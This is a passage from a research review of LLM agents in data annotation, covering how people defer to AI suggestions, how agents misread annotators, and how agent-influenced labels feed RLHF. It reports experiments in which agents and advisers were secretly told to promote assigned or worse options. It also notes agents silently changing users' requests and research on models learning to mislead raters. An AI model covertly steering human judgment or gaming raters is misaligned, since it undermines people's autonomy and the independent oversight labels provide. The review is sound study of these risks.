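A few gold labels without explanations seem to add little to written guidelines. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. Giving the models the existing human guidelines raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27 over a short prompt, depending on the model and dataset. The models then compared their output with gold labels for ten documents and revised the guidelines, which usually raised F1 by another 0.01 to 0.03.

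One revision shows that a correction can apply too broadly. A model had missed conditions that appeared in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". It wrote a rule that said IF a condition appears in such a list, THEN label every item, EXCEPT in certain cases, such as when the name only describes a gene. On the ten documents, the number of disease mentions missed in this way fell from seven to one, but the new rule also caused a false label in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver".

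A project needs a way to catch rules like this. Kim and colleagues' procedure discards the latest revision if it does not improve results on the ten documents. Agile Deliberation checks each possible definition against all the images the user has labelled. Both checks depend on human labels and reuse the cases that the rule was written to fix. A separate set of gold labels would give a fairer test, and it could be quite small because a project would use it only to compare two versions of a codebook.

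For some items, no rule may be worth writing. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by counting them all as "no", can raise agreement but make the results less valid. If the goal is to count something, they suggest leaving such texts uncategorized and reporting a range. Suppose a project has 1,000 sentences, of which 300 clearly express the relation "lived in", 600 clearly do not, and 100 could go either way. The share that expresses the relation is between 30%, if none of the unclear sentences count, and 40%, if they all do. To avoid reading all 1,000 sentences, people can judge a random sample for ambiguity and use disagreement between models to estimate how many of the rest are unclear. The range will be too narrow if people wrongly treat unclear sentences as clear.

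## How far do people adopt the agent's view?

Where more than one answer is defensible, people usually end up with the one that an AI system favours. The evidence from annotation comes from systems that suggest a label without discussing it. The best evidence on conversation comes from statistical analysis, where professionals worked with an agent that argued for randomly chosen options. None of these experiments tested an agent that discusses labels with annotators. (Khadar and colleagues' Socratic agent did discuss labels, and people came away surer of their answers, but it had no assigned view whose influence anyone could measure.)

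### Labels that a system suggests

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations. For the main experiment, they read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "family and friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. One group worked unaided. The others saw the labels GPT-4 had picked, which were listed as "Suggested tags", listed as "Suggested tags from AI", or highlighted in the form. Five people in each group labelled each quote.

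To measure the influence of the suggestions, the researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also applied.

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three formats. The formats differ by only six points in the first row, so telling people that the tags came from AI did little to deter them. Highlighting produced the highest share of unanimous decisions, at 38%.

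People who saw suggestions took longer per quote (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54 for the unaided group), but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did about as well as the unaided group on check questions, which suggests that they were still reading the quotes. But the researchers had picked those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the questions could not test whether people still judged doubtful quotes for themselves.

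The suggestions also changed the label totals. By majority vote, unaided annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes, and annotators who saw suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. In a count of why people chose to get vaccinated, this difference would move the label from the rarest of three personal motives to a tie for second place.

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when the researchers judged it against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had improved. GPT-4's score rose most, from 0.20 to 0.76, for "health education and support". It may have applied that label differently from people, in which case the annotators adopted its definition along with its suggestions. For talk about life after the pandemic,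 where GPT-4 already agreed well with the unaided annotators, the score stayed at 0.81.

Nobody knows whether the labels got better or worse, because the researchers compared them with the unaided majority and not with experts' gold labels. An annotator with 20 boxes to consider for every quote can easily overlook one that fits, so a suggestion may be a reminder that is sensible to accept. Deliberately wrong suggestions give a cleaner test of whether people adopt the agent's view, because someone who accepts one has not simply been reminded of a label that fits.

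In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the right values. Each screen presented a figure as right "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person judged ten figures. The results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

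People judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly, depending on the version of the task. Accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every one 57%, so people were doing some checking. They rejected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those that came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the annotation rules.

This last type of error is the most relevant to annotation agents, which deal with cases where the rules are hard to apply. But some people who accepted a wrong figure may have misunderstood the rule rather than deferred, and would have chosen the same figure alone. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many did. Misunderstanding certainly played a part, because 79% of people rejected a correct figure for one table where confirming it took specialist knowledge.

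Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through, but they also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). With a larger share of wrong suggestions, the same reluctance to object would have lowered accuracy. An annotation agent that asks for reasons only when an annotator disagrees with it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

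Just under half of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics were more accurate even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in general.

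The test also favoured sceptics because most of the suggestions were wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 50% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 63%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would reach 77%. So the experiment does not show that sceptics make better annotators when the system is usually right.

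Early mistakes did not make people more wary. Participants who first saw three wrong figures treated the next seven much like participants who first saw three right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect.

### When the agent argues for its view

In a conversation, the agent can defend its view and the person can push back. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, tested how much influence an agent has under those conditions. In the trial, 50 people who estimate causal effects for a living spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to work out what an advice programme had achieved for members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

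The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | Options |
| --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By their results, adjusted for other differences, or by how their results changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme |
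| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce |

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to promote the assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

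Using a coin flip to decide which option the agent favours makes it possible to measure the agent's influence when neither option is wrong. Simply counting how often people agree with the agent isn't enough, because they may already have had the same preference. Suppose all analysts ignore the agent and 80% prefer yield per hectare. When the agent favours yield per hectare, 80% will seem to follow it. When it favours the other measure, only 20% will. The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the average is 50%, whatever the split of preferences, and a rate well above that must come from the agent's influence.

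On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the agent been randomly assigned to favour the other option. In the remaining 28%, people would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent happened to favour that choice half the time, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts the result with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

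Cornelißen reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent favoured the other, they switched 60% of the time. That figure probably rests on about two dozen decisions, since participants took a position first on only 23% of roughly 200 decisions and the agent would have disagreed with about half of those.

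The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. People were 17 points more likely to recommend the policy the agent favoured, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each person made only one recommendation, so the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect.

The agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This mechanism is plausible because the choice of measure and method affects the estimate, which then points towards expanding or ending the programme. The result still needs confirming in a larger group.

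An annotation agent could have the same kind of indirect influence. If it convinces an annotator that a sentence "expresses" a relation only when the sentence states it outright, the agent has decided the Litvinenko label without suggesting a label itself.

### What people remembered and reported

Afterwards, participants accurately recalled most of their decisions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

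The 15% figure is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it may seem. People who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them, and an analyst who learned a method from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook. The figure does show that a reviewer can learn little from a written justification about who did the thinking. Turner similarly thinks that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

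A reviewer also could not have used confidence to identify the participants who followed the agent on every decision. According to Cornelißen, these participants were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else, and nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

### How much of this carries over to annotation

The trial was small, but 50 people making four decisions each is enough to rule out chance as an explanation for the 86%. It is more doubtful that annotators would follow an agent as often. This agent was instructed to promote one option, whereas Khadar and colleagues' agent was instructed to draw no conclusions. The trial also used only one task, with artificial data. Participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after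 the first 17 participants had started, but the main result is large enough that this probably doesn't explain it.

In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) points out that the task had low stakes and little to do with values. Lasser hypothesizes that an agent has less influence when its bias runs against a person's own, or when the task is important to them. If so, an annotator may easily follow the agent on whether a holiday flat counts as a residence, because few people care about the answer, but resist when the agent calls an insult harmless. The trial did not vary either factor, so the hypothesis remains untested.

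Annotators also differ from the analysts in having a codebook. When it has a clear rule, they can check the agent's argument against that rule. But they are most likely to consult an agent when the codebook does not settle the case, which leaves them in much the same position as the analysts.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

Adopting an agent's view because it gave a good reason is different from deferring to it. Suppose an annotator has rejected the Litvinenko sentence, and the agent points out that the official guidelines count a home as a residence. If the annotator changes the label because of that rule, a colleague or the codebook could have had the same effect, and the annotator can apply the rule to the next sentence. An annotator who defers would have changed the label just because the agent disagreed, and has learned nothing to help with the next sentence.

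On items with a right answer, persuasion is safer than deference because people can reject a bad argument. Annotators who always defer are exactly as accurate as the agent. But persuasion is still not very safe. In the MicroTalk prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many people as good ones did.

Good reasons offer much less protection against arbitrary influence when both answers are defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent made an honest case for whichever option the coin had picked. Even if every participant weighed that case carefully, most would have accepted the opposite case had they heard it instead. Cornelißen notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often did not ask. The arguments they heard may have been sound, but they supported only one option.

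Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants who repeated the agent's arguments were persuaded or simply went along. Some may have been convinced, while others may have accepted the agent's choice so they could get on with the work, then used its words when they had to explain themselves.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied AI advisers that argued for options designed to be worse. Their trial appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it. Before and after talking to an adviser, 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with a fight with a friend. One option was the best for the situation.

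Two of the three advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of those also used established influence techniques. The odds that people would prefer a worse option were about five to eight times as high with these two advisers as with the neutral one. The share of people who did so rose by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones. Even so, 76% to 87% of people called these advisers helpful.

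Good reasons can't explain that shift, because the better option had the stronger case. But the shift doesn't prove that people deferred to the agent either. One of the worse options was a product that did not exist, and someone who believes a false description can reason well from it and still choose badly.

The experiments therefore differ in which explanations they leave open:

| Experiment | What the system provided | What could explain people's choices |
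| --- | --- | --- |
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | Labels without reasons | Deference, or a reminder of a label they had overlooked |
| Beck and colleagues | Right and wrong figures without reasons | Deference, or mistakes they would have made alone |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Honest arguments for one of two defensible options | Deference, or persuasion by one side of the case |
| Sabour and colleagues | Arguments for a worse option | Deference, or persuasion by bad or false arguments |

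An experiment on annotation could separate these explanations by randomising which label the agent favours and varying what annotators see. For sentences that the codebook doesn't settle, some annotators would see only the agent's preferred label, others only its argument, and others both. If the label alone moved people as much as the label with an argument, the argument would be adding little. If the argument moved them just as much when they thought another annotator had written it, the agent's authority would not be the cause. Annotators in *ReasonScaffold* read a model's reasoning with its label hidden, which matches the argument-only condition, but none of them saw the label alone.

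### Do experts resist better?

The evidence is mixed on whether experts defer less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people who used AI systems to interpret data or make decisions. Many studies in this field report automation bias, which the survey defines as always trusting a system's recommendations over one's own judgement, but others found little or none. Studies of experts conflict even when they use the same basic setup, in which the system recommends one option and the expert accepts or rejects it.

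Ziadeh and Knoche blame part of the confusion on vague task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users. They also distinguish between expertise in the subject, in data analysis and in AI. In those terms, the participants in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial were experts in analysis and beginners in agriculture. Someone who had worked with farming cooperatives might have had firm views on whether yield per hectare was the right measure. The trial therefore provides little evidence about annotators who know their subject well, such as the tutoring experts who had spent six months on their codebook.

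Some evidence suggests that expertise helps people check an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals completed a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less as a result. The sample was small, and thinking aloud may itself make people more careful.

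This does not necessarily contradict the Anthropic trial. A knowledgeable person can find the mistake in an invalid solution. When the agent picks one of two defensible options, there is no mistake to find, so expertise helps only if it includes a view on which option is better. Beck and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since people caught most errors they could see by looking at the table but few that required knowledge they lacked.

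Conversation could also make experts less critical of an agent's proposals. Ziadeh and Knoche describe "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they mistake its output for a product of their own knowledge or input. An annotation agent could easily create that impression by asking an expert several questions before proposing a rule. The expert would recognise their own answers in the rule and might overlook what the agent had added. None of the studies here tested this with annotators.

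### When everyone gets the same advice

In the trial, coin flips assigned the agent's leans, so different participants got different advice, which would not happen with an ordinary agent. Cornelißen reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An agent shared by all of a project's annotators would therefore probably push most of them in the same direction.

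That raises agreement whether or not the direction is right, and the effect can be large. Imagine two annotators who label sentences on which people split evenly between "yes" and "no". Working alone, they agree on half of the sentences, and kappa is 0. Then both consult an agent that favours "yes" on half of the sentences and "no" on the rest, and each of them independently follows it 86% of the time, as the analysts did. They agree whenever both follow it or neither does:

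0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

Chance agreement is still 0.50, so kappa rises to (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. With three such annotators, the majority would side with the agent on 95% of the sentences.

The 86% comes from a different task, so the rate for labelling could be higher or lower. But the New York experiment found this kind of rise in real annotation. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied went from 8% to as much as 38%.

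## How does an agent misread what an annotator means?

An agent can misread an annotator by filling in something they left unsaid, by recording more than they said, or by losing track of an earlier remark. The codebook may then contain a view under the annotator's name that differs from the one they hold. The usual safeguard is a read-back, in which the agent restates what it understood so that the annotator can correct it. No published study appears to have measured how often agents misread annotators, so the evidence comes from chatbots, scientific assistants and coding tools.

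### Five kinds of misreading

These invented exchanges all concern the label "lived in".

| Misreading | What the annotator says | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unasked assumption | "He had a home there, so yes." | Takes "home" to mean a main home and never checks |
| Overstatement | "I'd probably count a second home." | Records that second homes always count |
| Overgeneralisation | "'Brought up in Los Angeles' counts." | Records that any mention of a city counts |
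| Following the last remark | "Rented holiday flats don't count." Later, about one such flat: "Hmm, maybe he did live there." | Drops the rule without asking what changed |
| Lost correction | Early on: "Working in a city isn't enough." | Many messages later, counts a man who "worked in Boston for years" |

(An agent can also misread the codebook itself, as Khadar and colleagues' agent did when it told people that a sentence must state the relation explicitly.)

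An agent can hardly avoid following an expert's latest remark, because the remark may be a real change of mind. Checking whether the expert gave a reason for it helps. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of chatbots that tell patients how urgently they need care, describes a clear failure in which a chatbot correctly told a simulated patient to seek emergency help. The chatbot withdrew its warning after the patient played the symptom down without adding any medical information.

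### From one remark to three wrong labels

Suppose an agent asks an expert about a singer who was "brought up in Los Angeles", and the expert replies that this counts as having lived there. The agent writes in the codebook that any mention of a city counts. Models then apply this rule to three new sentences:

| Sentence | Agent's rule | Expert's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ortiz flew to Chicago for a conference." | Expressed | Not expressed: this is a visit |
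| "Lindqvist commutes to an office in Boston." | Expressed | Not expressed: this is a workplace |
| "Haddad died in a rented holiday flat in London." | Expressed | Not expressed: this is a holiday rental |

The expert's "yes" fits many rules. Growing up in a city might count, or any long stay, or any personal tie to the place. All of these rules, including the agent's, correctly label the Los Angeles sentence, so testing the new rule on the sentence it came from would not reveal the mistake.

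A read-back would come after the expert's reply and before the agent changes the codebook. If the agent wrote, "I'll record that any sentence mentioning a city expresses 'lived in'. Is that right?", the expert would probably object at once, which would prevent all three errors.

A read-back catches a misreading only if it states the rule that the agent is about to record. If the agent writes only "So 'brought up in Los Angeles' counts", the expert will rightly agree, and the agent can still record the rule about any mention of a city. The read-back works better still if it includes a consequence of the rule, such as that Ortiz would now count as having lived in Chicago, because a surprising case is easier to notice than a loose phrase.

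Some misunderstandings remain even after an exact read-back, because the agent and the expert can interpret the same sentence differently. If the agent writes "A home in the city counts", the expert may agree while thinking of any home, but the agent will apply the rule only to main homes.

### Why people approve a wrong read-back

An expert may also miss an error in a read-back that opens with their own point, because they recognise the point and stop reading carefully. For example, the agent might write, "That makes sense. Growing up in a city clearly means living there, so I'll count sentences that connect a person with a city." The error is in the last few words, which would also include sentences about people who never lived in the city.

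An experiment with 180 people suggests that this danger is real. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), participants used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant then judged three prepared answers, two of which broke a requirement still visible on the screen.

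| | No questions first | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any answer. Both groups were about equally good at telling correct answers from flawed ones, accepting correct answers more often by 22 points without the questions and 24 points with them.

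People also accepted more of the flawed answers when the chatbot had asked about the part of the decision that contained the error (60%) than when it had not (43%). In the smart-lock task, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit that preference but took two weeks to arrive. This resembles the Los Angeles case, where the agent keeps the expert's point but adds a mistake to it.

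Part of the effect may have come from better answers rather than the questions themselves. The chatbot used people's replies to match its answers to their preferences, while people who had answered no questions got a random option, which some may have rejected because it did not suit them. Zheng and colleagues did not separate the two explanations because they wanted to study questions as people normally encounter them. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary scenario, and an expert may read a rule for their own project more carefully.

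Still, people in the experiment accepted more flawed answers even though they knew exactly what the chatbot had asked them. This casts doubt on a common view of clarifying questions, which Tanjim and colleagues rate as "no risk if wrong" because the user is fully aware of them.

### The questions that agents don't ask

An annotator can notice an assumption in an agent's read-back only if the agent includes it. People in conversation usually check that they have understood each other well enough to continue, which is called grounding. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared grounding in real conversations between people and OpenAI's models with grounding in conversations where a person played the assistant. They used a model to classify the messages.

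One study's headline finding is that language models ask for clarification a third as often as people do. This compares AI assistants, which asked in 2% of their turns, with their users, who asked in 6%. Human assistants also asked in only 2% of their turns. Users had to correct a misunderstanding much more often with AI assistants (18% of the users' turns) than with human ones (3%). The datasets contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the number of clarifying questions alone does not seem to explain this difference.

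After an exchange had gone well, human assistants asked follow-up questions for further details much more often than AI assistants did. AI assistants instead provided more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They also often said that they understood, which Shaikh and colleagues think gives users a false sense of understanding. An annotator may likewise take "Got it" as evidence that the agent has understood a rule.

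Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In one of the datasets, 12% of users' opening turns signalled a misunderstanding. After a turn like that, the next one signalled another 30% of the time. The first misunderstanding may have caused the second, or some requests may have been harder to understand throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, some of which needed a clarifying or follow-up question. The models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of those that did.

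Newer models told to look for problems do better but still miss many. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,142 requests to set up scientific calculations. Experts had removed necessary details from clear requests or added contradictions to them. The assistant could ask one question per turn before writing its final version of the task, with a limit of 11 turns. A language model played the user and answered from a hidden copy of the complete request.

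To get full credit, an assistant had to fix every problem, preserve the user's purpose, and raise each problem with the user. On requests with missing details, GPT-5.2 did best, at 52.7%. On contradictory requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 82.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 56.0%. Scores also varied by subject. With missing details, the best score was 72.1% for partial differential equations but only 29.8% for fluid mechanics. Choices about numerical methods were especially likely to go unresolved.

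The models also reached the right final version without raising every problem. These silent repairs account for an average of 8.2% of the requests with missing details and 14.7% of the contradictory ones. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 31.5% of the contradictory requests about partial differential equations but didn't earn full credit for any of them because it hadn't discussed all the problems with the user.

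Even a correct silent repair can be a problem in annotation, because the expert would never learn that there was a choice to make and so could not tell whether the agent had guessed right.

The scores for raising problems are less certain than those for the final version. Another model assigned the scores, and it agreed with a human rater on 71% of a sample when judging whether the assistant had earned full credit, compared with 88% when judging only the final version.

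Agents that asked more questions would make fewer silent assumptions, but asking also carries a security risk. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that waiting for clarification can make agents more vulnerable to instructions planted by outsiders.

### What gets lost in a long exchange

An agent may accept a correction and still fail to act on it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's performance drops when it gets its instructions in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One arithmetic problem, for example, became a question about when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages on how many snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

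Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the model got the instruction piece by piece than when it got the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried repeating the user's earlier messages to two models:

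| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, with a full recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, which is encouraging for read-backs. However, this recap was always accurate, and an agent that has misunderstood an annotator will repeat the misunderstanding in its recap.

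Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so a correction in the middle of a session is particularly easy to miss. When the researchers repeated the same conversation, results differed by about 50 points between a good run and a bad one. Two experts who gave an agent the same answers could therefore end up with noticeably different codebooks.

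*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models can do the task but perform worse in multi-turn conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, not simply because they are unreliable. In its experiments, a second model rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss in performance. This supports spelling out what the annotator means. But the second model relied on patterns in past conversations, so it could also guess wrong without the user noticing.

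*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that users later replaced or withdrew. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more of this outdated information. Even models given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted did worse than models given the task in a single message. So even after an expert approves a perfect read-back of their intent, the agent may still act on an instruction the expert has withdrawn.

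Annotation projects can partly avoid this problem by giving the models that label the data the finished codebook without the conversation that produced it. The agent can then misread the expert only while writing the codebook, which people can inspect.

At the writing stage, an agent that adds a rule may damage an older one. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), models revised a program over eight turns as the requirements grew. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

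### Have newer models solved this?

Newer models still lose performance in long conversations, though the size of the loss depends on the model and the test. When Laban's team repeated their experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes a comparison with the single list of pieces, and on that basis the original loss would have been about 36%.

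Two other tests also found lower scores later in the dialogue, but neither establishes why. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, but the follow-ups may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both opening requests (74.7%) and second follow-ups (68.6%). However, the model that judged the answers could not see evidence from earlier in the dialogue, so it may have marked some good answers down.

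Training can apparently remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on piecemeal instructions and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance, although the smallest model became worse at single-turn tasks. A model's overall ability does not reliably predict whether it needs such training. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found that a very capable model could lose its entire advantage once a conversation had several turns.

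Much of this evidence depends on simulated users, whose differences from real users could bias the results in either direction. Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, since their simulated user never strays from the topic and eventually reveals everything the model needs. But real people also help the model more in some ways. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that, in the real conversations it examined, people revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and a third of their messages only repeated earlier information. Such repetition raised scores in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

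Simulated users would be especially misleading in a test of read-backs. *PRISM-X* (2026) rated how readily users agreed with and flattered an assistant, on a scale from 1 to 10. Real people averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. A simulated annotator might therefore approve a wrong summary that a real one would reject.

### When the annotator has no settled meaning

These tests all depend on the user wanting something definite, but an expert's view of the same item can change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01).

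Individual researchers' ratings were less steady than that small average suggests. One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than ordinary variation. The researchers' priorities were steadier, with no detectable change in the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. An agent may therefore get a more lasting answer by asking an expert which considerations matter than by asking for a score.

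The researchers also tested learning from a single round of ratings by using the first ratings to tune a system that selected AI-generated ideas. Its new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the rating of the unchanged idea had risen by more than that. Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that the improvement did not last. Their corrected estimate is a loss of 0.16 points, though the uncertainty range includes a gain of up to 0.45.

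If an expert accepts a holiday flat in March and rejects it in April, the agent's record of the first answer was accurate but is now out of date. Telling this apart from a misreading requires both the expert's original words and the rule the agent made from them.

A misreading is harder to identify when the expert had no view on the question. The rule that any mention of a city counts is clearly a misreading, because the expert would have rejected it on seeing what it implied. But suppose the agent writes that someone who spent every childhood summer in Los Angeles also lived there. The expert may never have considered such a case, and if so, the agent has made a new decision rather than misread the expert's view.

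*Who Validates the Validators?* found that people often work out their criteria while they judge cases, so the expert may not think about childhood summers until the agent reads the rule back. If they approve the rule, they may be forming a view with the agent's wording in front of them, much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial took up the options their agent favoured. Their approval shows that they accept the rule now, but they may not have meant it when they said that "brought up in Los Angeles" counts.

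## What goes wrong when these labels train or test other AI systems?

Developers rely on human labels as an independent check on AI systems, but the labels are less independent when an agent helps to form them. If annotators adopt the agent's mistakes, voting no longer removes them. A model trained on the labels can learn the same mistakes, and a test built from the labels will score them as correct answers. However, people working without the agent's help miss many errors in AI output.

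### From a label to a trained model

Developers train many chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, and people rate or compare them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what the developer wants (such as correct answers) from what human raters approve, and both from what the reward model predicts the raters would approve. The reward model picks up the raters' weaknesses, so an annotation agent that talks to the raters can affect everything the model learns from their ratings.

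The raters' rubric can have gaps like any other codebook. Suppose it tells raters to prefer the more helpful answer but does not say whether a warning about uncertainty makes an answer less helpful. Working alone, raters might split evenly between a confident answer and a cautious one. If an agent asks every rater whether the warning gets in the way, the split might become 60 to 40 in favour of the confident answer. A common type of reward model turns such splits into scores:

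P(raters prefer the confident answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the score of the confident answer and r₂ is the score of the cautious one. An even split gives both answers the same score. A 60 to 40 split gives a gap between the scores of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training can turn that small gap into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β. The best the model can do under this penalty is:

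new odds of a confident answer = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

If β is 0.1, a model that gave confident answers half the time before training will give them about 98% of the time afterwards. Real training may stop well short of this, but it shifts the model in the same direction. Random rater errors are less dangerous because they favour neither style and only move the split back towards even.

### From a label to a test score

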